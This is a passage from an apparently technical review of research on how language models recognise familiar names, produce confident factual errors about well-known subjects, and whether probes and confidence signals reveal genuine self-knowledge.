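Recognition also seems to affect whether the model retrieves facts. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of the later heads extract facts from the end of a name. These later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" feature increased it. This resembles Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account, in which familiarity determines whether a person begins to search memory.

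The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, yet the features controlled refusal in the chat version. Chat training therefore probably used a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining. Refusal examples would have taught the model how to respond to names it could already recognise as unfamiliar.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features may be a form of self-knowledge. The labels came from the model's own answers, which supports this reading because the features then track what that particular model can recall. But most entities that a small model can recall two facts about are also famous, so the experiment can't separate knowledge from exposure. Each label also applies to a whole entity rather than a single fact. Isaac Newton would count as known after two correct answers, and the "known" feature would presumably also be active for a question about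 his grandmother. The researchers point out that recognising entities doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

The features also had little influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given film or song, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards yes even for unknown entities, and steering shifted the answer only slightly.

### Why a recognised name can lead to an invented answer

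*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper uses attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin isn't a known athlete, and Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him as a sports figure. When the researchers removed the chat format and gave Claude only the beginning of a sentence about Batkin's sport, it imitated ordinary text and completed the sentence with "pickleball".

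According to the attribution graph, the chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names, which any name seems to activate at first, strengthen this default. When Claude recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, features for that person activate features the researchers call "known entity" and "known answer". These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "basketball".

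The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher at Anthropic, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough for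 the Karpathy question, Claude declined to answer.

This is the clearest example so far of the familiarity hypothesis. Claude recognised Karpathy's name, and that recognition helped turn off the refusal even though Claude didn't have the fact. The label "known answer" is therefore misleading here, because the features were responding to the name.

Anthropic's researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They report that activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and that most interventions had to be very strong to have an interesting effect. Their analysis covers only a handful of questions, so it doesn't show how often recognition leads to an invented answer.

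*Beyond Questions* (2026) reports a pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.4, that such a mechanism could produce. From the least to the most popular entities, the model's recall rose from 34% to 47%, while its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, fell from 69% to 62%. A model that says more about familiar subjects might well get a larger share of it wrong. But DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose with popularity, so the pattern isn't general. Detectors that treat a familiar name as a sign of a reliable answer would miss these errors about familiar entities.

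### A matter of degree or a simple yes or no

A model's recognition of a name could be close to a yes-or-no signal, or it could be stronger for names that appeared more often in the training data. Ferrando and colleagues couldn't distinguish these possibilities because they discarded entities that fell between known and unknown.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, began with a simple contrast. The study used four Bielik models, which their developers built for Polish and which have between 1.5 billion and 11 billion parameters. It asked them who or what various athletes, cities, writers and musicians were. For each type there were 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka measured the models' activations at the end of the question, before they had written any of the answer. One measure was how concentrated the activity was in a few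 neurons:

C = Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

Here aᵢ is the activation of the i-th neuron. C is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity, and 0.001 if the activity is spread equally over 1,000 neurons.

The better of two such measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 for every type and model. Brzezinka chose the best layer and measure for each model after seeing the results, but this choice alone would rarely have produced an AUROC much above 0.7. Famous athletes were just as easy to separate from obscure real ones, so the signal doesn't depend on invented names looking odd.

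These models were much better at recognising a person's name than at giving correct facts about that person. The table counts the famous athletes for whom all five of a model's sampled answers were correct. The strict judge had no detailed rubric and could reject an answer for being cut off. The lenient judge required the person's identity, sport and major achievements to be right.

| Bielik model | Correct, strict judge | Correct, lenient judge |
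|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but the model often identified an athlete correctly and then made up achievements for them. The four models also almost never used this signal to refuse or hedge. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, they refused twice and hedged once.

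In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models from four families for degrees of familiarity. The test used 1,200 real Polish entities, spread across ten levels of popularity as measured by Polish Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the most popular entities from the invented ones, then checked whether the probe's score rose with popularity among all the real entities.

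| Family | Models tested | Rank correlation of score with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, built for Polish | 4 | 0.351 to 0.567 |
| PLLuM, further trained on Polish | 3 | 0.277 to 0.359 |
| Gemma 4 | 2 | 0.092 to 0.093 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | −0.005 to 0.111 |

Probes separated real from invented entities in every model family, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 for the largest model in each. A classifier that used only the letter sequences in the names reached 0.79, so part of this separation may come from how the names look. Probe scores rose clearly with popularity only in the models adapted to Polish.

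Training on Polish text probably explains the difference. Two of the PLLuM models were built from other companies' models, which Brzezinka also tested. The correlation rose from 0.102 for Mistral NeMo to 0.277 for the PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.193 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.359 for its PLLuM version. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3's correlation stayed low from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

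These results do not establish that recognition is yes-or-no in Gemma and Qwen. Their training text may contain too little about most of these entities to create degrees of familiarity. Page views on Polish Wikipedia may also be a poor measure of exposure for models that learned mostly from text in other languages. And because the probe learned to separate two extremes, its training did not require it to distinguish the cases between them.

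Other evidence suggests that familiarity is a matter of degree. For OLMo and GPT-J, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* shows that measurements of a model's internal representations can predict approximately how often a term occurred in its training text, much better than the model's output probabilities or accuracy alone. The method also worked on a model it hadn't been fitted to. The same results show something like a threshold. A relation, such as the one between a country and its largest city, reliably took a simple form once its subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, about 2,000 times in GPT-J and about 4,000 times in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. But these figures are averages over whole relations, so they don't show how many mentions a model needs before it recognises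 a particular entity.

A graded signal can still produce a yes-or-no decision, because a model must either answer or decline. Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters was the only one of the twelve models that regularly declined. Among famous athletes, it tended to decline for those for whom its activations showed less familiarity, with an AUROC of 0.955. Brzezinka then steered it along a direction computed from the difference between famous and unfamiliar athletes. Reducing familiarity raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Increasing it cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones.

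Refusals changed steadily as the steering became stronger, as one would expect if each name had its own degree of familiarity and the model refused whenever this fell below some threshold. Steering along random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and mostly ruined the text. As with Ferrando's experiment, though, this result shows that familiarity can control refusal, but not that it normally does. The steering also acted on every token of the answer, and Brzezinka computed the direction from the same athletes used to test it.

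Gemma's refusals depended on more than familiarity. It declined 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their occupation, but only 3% of the time for cities. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never declined in 1,600 answers each. Whether a model declines therefore depends on its training after pretraining as well as on whether the entity is familiar. A separate familiarity probe could help when a model fails to decline, for example by triggering a lookup for unfamiliar entities.

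The probe scores may also contain information about the model itself, because in the largest Bielik and Qwen3 models they helped predict errors even after the analysis controlled for page views and entity type. But page views are an imperfect measure of exposure, so the scores may predict errors partly because they measure exposure better than page views do. The Qwen3 result also depends on very few successes, since the model answered mostly correctly about only 7 of 240 real entities.

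### Signals for the particular fact

A model may recognise an entity's name but know only some facts about it, so recognition alone is not enough to judge whether it knows a particular fact. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact but not another about 1,865 (51%) of 3,669 players, films, cities and songs. They therefore looked for a signal that depends on the fact as well as the entity.

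Researchers gave language models sentences that stopped just before a fact, such as the name of a film's director. They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations at that point, to predict whether the model could correctly supply the fact. On test sentences, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the Pythia models, the AUROC was 0.55 at 70 million parameters, hardly better than guessing, and about 0.84 to 0.86 from 1.4 billion upwards. The signal appeared early in the training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

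Tamoyan and colleagues used a generous definition of a known fact. They looked at where the tokens of the correct answer ranked among all the tokens the model might write next. A fact counted as known if more of its answer's tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. A fact could therefore count as known even if the correct name was the model's 400th choice. Predicting whether a fact is known in this sense is easier than predicting whether the model will give the correct answer.

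Some kinds of fact are easier for models than others, so the probe could also have relied partly on the kind of question, without detecting whether the model had stored the particular fact. The AUROC covers many entities and several kinds of fact, so it doesn't show how well the probe would distinguish a known from a forgotten fact about the same person, which is the distinction needed for the question about Newton's grandmother.

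Small changes to the sentence made little difference to the probe's accuracy on Gemma 2 2B, which was 82% for the original sentences, about 80% when the name was in quotation marks and 79% after an unrelated sentence about a cat. Accuracy dropped to 65% when other facts about the same entity came first. Those facts may have obscured the signal, as the researchers suggest, or they may have changed what the model could recall while the labels stayed the same.

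Attempts to predict errors without such a generous definition have been less successful. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predicted whether a small Gemma chat model would answer correctly when it didn't refuse. The best feature reached an AUROC of 0.73, and it was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Brzezinka tried to separate correct from incorrect answers about famous athletes, where recognizing the name helps little. The results varied widely with the model and the definition of a correct answer. A probe on the largest Bielik model reached 0.93, but only nine of the 42 athletes were in the incorrect group, and Brzezinka calls the result suggestive.

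These results make it plausible that models have some information about particular facts before they answer, which would support the self-assessment hypothesis. They don't show that models use this information, because Tamoyan and colleagues didn't change the signal to see whether the model's answers or refusals changed too. The steering experiments on name recognition did run this kind of test, and they provide causal evidence that recognising a name can make a model answer. The evidence for a signal about the fact itself is so far only correlational.

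## Confident errors about well-known subjects

Barack Obama taught law and began his political career in Chicago, so text about him often mentions the city. This association can help a language model output the correct city when asked where he taught, but it could also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. In both cases the name is familiar and the city is closely linked to it, so the model's confidence and activations could be similar for the wrong answer and a recalled fact.

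Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call such an error an associated hallucination. They also use Obama as their example, but make a small error of this kind themselves by giving Chicago as the city where he studied. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. An unassociated hallucination is a wrong answer that depends little on the subject. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston might generate Portland as her birthplace because the sentence needs a city.

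### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on 12,293 queries built from Wikidata. Each query was an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the father of [person] is", and the answer was the person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The queries did not ask about birthplaces, so the example of Obama and Chicago is only an illustration.

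The researchers relied on an earlier account of how models recall facts. Early layers gather what the model associates with a name, attention in the middle layers carries this to the end of the sentence, and later layers pick out the answer. For each query, the researchers recorded the model's probabilities for the next token (P), then blocked attention to the name and recorded them again (Q). They measured the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

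JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JS is zero if blocking the name does not change the distribution, and highest if P and Q favour entirely different tokens. A wrong answer counted as associated if its shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

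| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 (29%) | 3,354 (27%) |
| Associated errors | 1,406 (11%) | 1,284 (10%) |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 (60%) | 7,655 (62%) |

The researchers also divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. The last two rows of this table follow from the first three.

| Llama 3 8B | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
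| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |
| Associated errors as a share of all errors | 1% | 29% |
| Associated errors as a share of associated and correct answers | 17% | 21% |

Associated errors are rare for obscure people but make up almost a third of the errors about the most popular ones. This is mainly because the model answers from its associations far more often when the person is well known. When it does so, its error rate is about the same for obscure and famous people, given that the 17% comes from rounded figures and could easily be a few points off.

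Across the whole sample, 1,406 (29%) of the 4,912 answers that were either associated or correct were wrong. This share is higher than in either group in the table, so it must be above 29% for moderately popular people. The model may be most likely to give an associated answer instead of the correct one when its training data contains a moderate amount of text about someone.

### Why detectors and refusal training miss these errors

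Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separated each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the end of the query | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
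| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Token probability and page views were no better than guessing on associated errors. An average over all errors would hide this, because only 16% of Llama's errors were associated errors. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.49 on those and 0.86 on the others, so its average would be about 0.80 (0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86).

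The researchers also fine-tuned one version of Llama to decline 1,000 queries that had produced unassociated errors and to answer 1,000 it had got right. On new queries, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among those it had originally answered correctly. Another version, trained to decline queries that had produced associated errors, declined only 33% of new queries of that type. Cheang and colleagues suggest that associated errors have too little in common for the model to learn a general pattern.

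Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, also found that a probe trained on errors made with high certainty did only 1% to 5% better than general methods. They studied questions that three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong after changes to the prompt.

### How far the labels determine the result

Cheang and colleagues chose the associated errors because blocking attention to the name changed the output a lot. As they acknowledge, these errors are therefore expected to resemble correct answers in how they use attention. To check the result in other ways, they corrupted the model's activations at the name and, separately, at the end of the query. Both changes had large effects on correct answers and associated errors, and smaller effects on unassociated errors.

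These checks are less independent than they seem, because they also measure how much the output changes. Almost any disruption will change the output a lot when a model gives one name a probability of 95%, but will change it less when the model spreads its probability over hundreds of names. The threshold therefore probably selects confident errors whatever their cause, which would partly explain why token probability can't separate them from correct answers.

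Measurements that don't use the model's output are better evidence. In Llama, the activations at the name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated errors in the middle layers. Page views, which don't come from the model, also link associated errors to well-known people.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, had a similar problem and tested how much of their result remained without it. They put each question three times to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and separated wrong answers that a model repeated from those that varied. Disagreement between the three answers detected the varied errors much better than the repeated ones, with an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 higher. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had used agreement between the answers to form the two groups.

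They then kept the groups but changed the detector. The gap fell to between 0.13 and 0.29 when they compared the wording of the full responses, and to between 0.08 and 0.26 when they compared meaning. Repeated answers tend to come with similar wording, so these tests still partly measure agreement. The strictest test used signals from a single response in two diffusion models, which produce text by gradually filling in masked words. In that test, the gap was between 0.04 and 0.16 and was statistically significant in four of six comparisons. Repeated errors seem harder to detect, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

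Whether an error looks confident depends on the model as well as the question. On 181 of the 347 questions that both diffusion models got wrong, LLaDA repeated its answer while Dream's answers varied. The reverse happened on 17.

Cheang's labels also show only that an answer depended on the name, not that the wrong answer often appeared with that name in the training text. A model could also use the name as a clue to someone's nationality. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one of the models that Darshan and colleagues tested answered baseball three times, though Noto plays football. It may have based that answer on his name being Japanese. Such clues probably explain few of Cheang's associated errors, because obscure people also have names that suggest a nationality, and only 1% of answers about them were associated errors.

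Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, report much better detection. They asked Llama 2 7B for the same fact in several ways and kept the facts it got right only some of the time. A classifier that tracked the output's probability from layer to layer detected the errors with 88% success. But in a sample of these errors, only about half named a wrong person, place or thing. The rest were irrelevant or uncertain, such as a reply that someone's profession was "not clear from the provided biographical information". Such replies may be easier to detect than a wrong name given with confidence, so this result doesn't contradict Cheang's. The type of error had no significant relation to popularity.

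### How a common association displaces a rare one

A model may have learned the right fact but still give a wrong answer because a more common association displaces it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. It happens when a question contains two conditions, A and B, but B hardly affects the answer:

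P(answer | A, B) ≈ P(answer | A)

If a model ignores the word "born" when asked which city Obama was born in, it is left with a question about Obama and a city, for which Chicago is a likely answer. When researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein.

To test whether unequal frequencies cause this, they fine-tuned five open models on invented facts. A training set might place most events in Dubai and one in Istanbul. The researchers then asked about the event in Istanbul and calculated

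R = P(Dubai | Istanbul event) / P(Dubai | Dubai event)

The denominator adjusts for how well the model learned the common answer. This table gives R for questions about where events took place.

| Common statements for each rare one | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 59% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-J 6B | 29% | 40% | 52% | 76% |

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens and fitted a formula to the results:

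R = α log(P / P₀)

Here P is the number of common statements for each rare one, and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to the error rate.

They fitted the same kind of formula to model size and to the relative length of the wording that common and rare statements share. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", six words are shared and only "singer" is distinctive, so the relative length is (6 + 1)/1 = 7. A model that overlooks "singer" may name Kim Jong Un. The formulas' predictions of error rates in fine-tuned models were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate.

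The figures in the table allow a rough check of the law. A straight line on a logarithmic scale through Llama's first and last results predicts 60% and 67% for the two in between, close to the actual 59% and 68%. The same method predicts 48% and 62% for GPT-J, well above the actual 40% and 52%. The law also can't hold at every ratio, because Llama's line would pass 100% at about 1,300 common statements for each rare one.

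These errors could mean that the model never learned the rare fact, not that the common one displaced it. However, the evidence points to displacement. The training sets contain one statement of the rare answer at every ratio of common to rare statements, and only the number of common statements changes. More errors at higher ratios therefore can't come from seeing the rare fact less often.

The researchers also devised a way to recover the rare answer. They hid one word of the question at a time to find a word that the model was ignoring. They then compared the model's predictions with and without that word:

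score(y) = log P(y | full question) − log P(y | question with the word hidden)

This favours answers that depend on the ignored word, and it raised accuracy on the invented data from 21% to 47% for Llama 2 and from 22% to 50% for Mistral. The models had therefore learned many rare answers that they didn't normally give. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found cases in which the correct answer became likely in a middle layer of Llama 2, but a wrong answer overtook it in later layers.

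Zhang and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that larger models show more overshadowing. In their 2024 tests on random tokens, the average error rate in the Pythia family was 77% at 160 million parameters, 78% at 1.4 billion and 82% at 2.8 billion. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models reached about 90%, but they differ from the Pythia models in more than size.

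It is also unclear how often overshadowing causes errors about real people and places. Ni and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be more popular than correct ones but to appear with the subject in fewer articles. In the Obama example, by contrast, the wrong city would appear with him more often than the right one.

### Evidence from larger models

The closest test in larger models comes from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They gave SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They took each model's most common answer out of ten and measured how strongly it was linked to the question in Wikipedia:

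J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

Average stated confidence and output consistency both rose with J. But these averages include correct answers, which probably also become more common as the link gets stronger, so they don't show that the models were more confident when wrong.

The detector results are better evidence. The researchers tested the detectors on the two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Every detector got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as J rose, and most were barely better than guessing for the strongest links. The problem that Cheang and colleagues found therefore also appears in models with 20 to 30 billion parameters.

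In one error, the model was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By the measure J, the wrong answer was three times as strongly linked to Adve's name as the right one, and about eight times as strongly linked to "computer scientist". The links to the profession were also far stronger than the links to Adve, so the model may have relied more on the description than on the name and given a typical answer for a computer scientist.

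Leading models can make such errors even when they can recall the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out. The models had to choose between the two names. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. In many cases, the model that chose wrongly could answer separate questions about the relevant facts.

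Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are common in pretraining. They support this with a theorem in which the more frequent association determines the answer, but the theorem assumes that the rest of the question doesn't change which of the two candidates is more plausible. Real models clearly use the rest of the question, since even the worst result was 63% correct. The study supports the idea that models can have learned a fact and fail to use it, but it doesn't show how much of that failure is due to frequency.

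Calderon and colleagues found that leading models often fail to directly recall facts they have stored, and report that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of these facts. They didn't test whether a more common association had displaced the correct answer, or how confident the models were when they were wrong.

### Confident guesses that are usually right

Wang and colleagues also studied associations under controlled conditions by inventing 20,000 people and linking their surnames to attributes such as birthplaces. A person's surname determined their birthplace with probability ρ, and otherwise the birthplace was random. They trained small models on text about half of these people, then asked for the birthplaces of people in the text and of new people whose names differed from theirs only in the middle name. Some detectors separated the two sets of answers well when ρ was 0, but most did poorly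 when it was 0.9.

Refusal training also became less effective as ρ rose. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters declined fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

Wang and colleagues count every answer about a new person as a hallucination. But when ρ is 0.9, guessing from the surname would be right about 90% of the time for people generated by the same rule, so a model that made this guess with 90% confidence would be well calibrated. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can't be used to tell a remembered fact from a good guess, but it doesn't show that the confidence is unjustified.

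Their mathematical argument has the same feature. They consider cases where the answer is +1 with probability 99% and −1 with probability 1%. The best prediction is the average, 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They prove that certain models that generalise well predict close to this value even on unseen cases. A detector that flags only weak predictions will miss the 1% of cases where the prediction is wrong.

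This fits the valid-cue hypothesis, because confidence in the association is justified on average even though some confident answers will be wrong. The confidence becomes excessive when people ask about exceptions more often than those exceptions appear in the training text. Questions about where famous people were born are a likely example, because many of these people became famous somewhere else.

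## Experiments that separate self-assessment from familiarity

Accuracy and confidence both usually rise with pretraining frequency, so researchers can't tell from the rise in confidence whether a model checks for a particular fact or only recognises a familiar name. To separate the two, they can compare equally familiar questions, vary familiarity or knowledge while holding the other fixed, or test whether a different model can predict the same errors.

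### Three tests

In this invented example, a model answers 200 questions, and its confidence depends only on how famous the subject is.

| | Famous subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 90 |
| Confidence in every answer | 90% | 10% |
| AUROC within the group | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The right answer has higher confidence than the wrong one in 8,100 of the 10,000 pairs and equal confidence in 1,800, so the overall AUROC is 0.90, which would be excellent for most measures of confidence. Within each group, however, the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. A model that assessed its own knowledge would score above 0.5 within the groups too.

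This test needs narrow groups. If "famous" covers everyone from Newton to a minor novelist, differences in fame within the group can push the AUROC above 0.5. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question avoids this problem, because the question is equally familiar both times. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison in models that pass text through the same layers several times. A probe read the model's activations early in its reasoning, before it had committed to an answer. With question difficulty controlled for, the activations added little to predictions across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which the question's familiarity can't explain. However, the model had already begun to reason, so the probe may have detected how that particular solution was going.

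The second test changes familiarity and knowledge separately, as Reder and Ritter did with people when they switched the operator in a practised arithmetic problem. With a language model, researchers can put related words before a question, without giving the answer, to raise familiarity, or fine-tune the model on new facts to add knowledge. But few changes affect only one. Related words may also help the model recall the answer, and teaching it a fact also exposes it to the subject again.

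The third test compares how well a model predicts its own errors with how well another model predicts them. If Llama predicts Qwen's errors as well as Qwen does, Qwen's predictions may need only question-side information. A tie is hard to interpret, though, because models trained on similar text tend to know the same things. Llama could therefore do well by predicting its own errors.

### The case for self-knowledge

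Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case for self-knowledge in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their measures, P(True), is the probability a model gives that an answer it has already proposed is correct. For another, P(IK), short for "I know", they trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly.

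Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models were also good at predicting P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, though calibration was worse there. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source text.

These results show that models have information that predicts their errors, but much of that information could be about the questions. A model that has seen thousands of its own right and wrong answers can learn that it does badly on sport and predict failure on any sports question. The effect of source texts is harder to explain this way, because the question stays the same while the available information changes. But a source text also surrounds the question with related words, which can raise a model's confidence even when they don't help it answer.

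### What the question alone gives away

A predictor with no access to a model can still do well at predicting its errors. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well, mainly for Llama 3 8B. They estimate the contribution of model-side information by subtraction:

A(φ(s_M)) ≈ A(φ(s_Q, s_M)) − A(φ(s_Q))

Here φ is a trained predictor, A is its score, such as AUROC, and s_Q and s_M are the question-side and model-side information. A probe on Llama's activations can use both kinds, and its score is the first term on the right. The researchers measured the second term, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), by training another predictor on the output of sBERT, a network with only 22.7 million parameters that converts a sentence into numbers representing its meaning. sBERT stores few facts and has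 no access to Llama, so this predictor has to rely on the question.

A predictor could use the question's domain as a shortcut. In ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, Llama's accuracy was very high in some domains and very low in others. Incomplete answer keys make this worse. For example, the key accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor could learn to expect an error whenever a question asks for someone's field. It could also use the type of question as a shortcut. In Mintaka, a set of questions written by crowd workers, Llama got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those that asked for a number.

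Seo and colleagues then removed question types from which the result could be guessed, or tested the predictors on domains that weren't in their training data. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the difference, calculated before rounding.

| Questions | Probe on Llama | Question alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
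| Mintaka | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new domains | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Explain | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

On the original ParaRel questions, a predictor given only the question achieved 84% of the probe's advantage over guessing. Most of the success of a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 may therefore come from recognising the kind of question. Without such shortcuts, the probes scored between about 0.69 and 0.73.

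Seo and colleagues also conclude that probes use more model-side information once the shortcuts are removed. The results on ParaRel and HotpotQA support this, but those on Mintaka barely do. The paper reports a difference of 0.085 for the original Mintaka questions, but its AUROCs give 0.104, which is close to the 0.112 found after the shortcuts are removed. On Explain, which asks for a description of a subject, the difference fell by more than half.

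The subtraction is only approximate, because the two kinds of information can overlap. A more serious problem for testing familiarity is that sBERT is too small to encode which names are famous. Llama's activations probably encode this, as other models' activations do, so fame may account for part of the difference that the formula attributes to the model. AQE can therefore show that a detector relies on topic or question type, but it can't rule out that the detector relies on familiarity.

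A few token probabilities hold little information, so they are less likely than activations to encode the topic. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for its first token. On ParaRel's new domains, this average had an AUROC of 0.731, above the probe's 0.703, although the probe was far better on the original questions. The pattern was the same for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

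Some tests of self-knowledge have the same correct answers for every model, however much it knows. SelfAware, for instance, asks models to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" Seo and colleagues therefore argue that the test measures reading comprehension.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A model trained to predict its accuracy from many of its own results might learn to assess its knowledge, or only which kinds of question it gets wrong. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Ministral and Phi families to find out which. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. Accuracy on each question was the probability the model gave to the correct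 option.

The researchers compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with output consistency, which they defined as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option gets the 97%. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if not.

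Before fine-tuning, the models stated their chance of being right as a percentage, and these percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned each model together with a linear probe that computed a confidence score from the model's final activations. These scores had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics that the training questions hadn't covered. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the method of measuring confidence also changed. The activations might have contained useful information before fine-tuning that the stated percentages didn't reflect.

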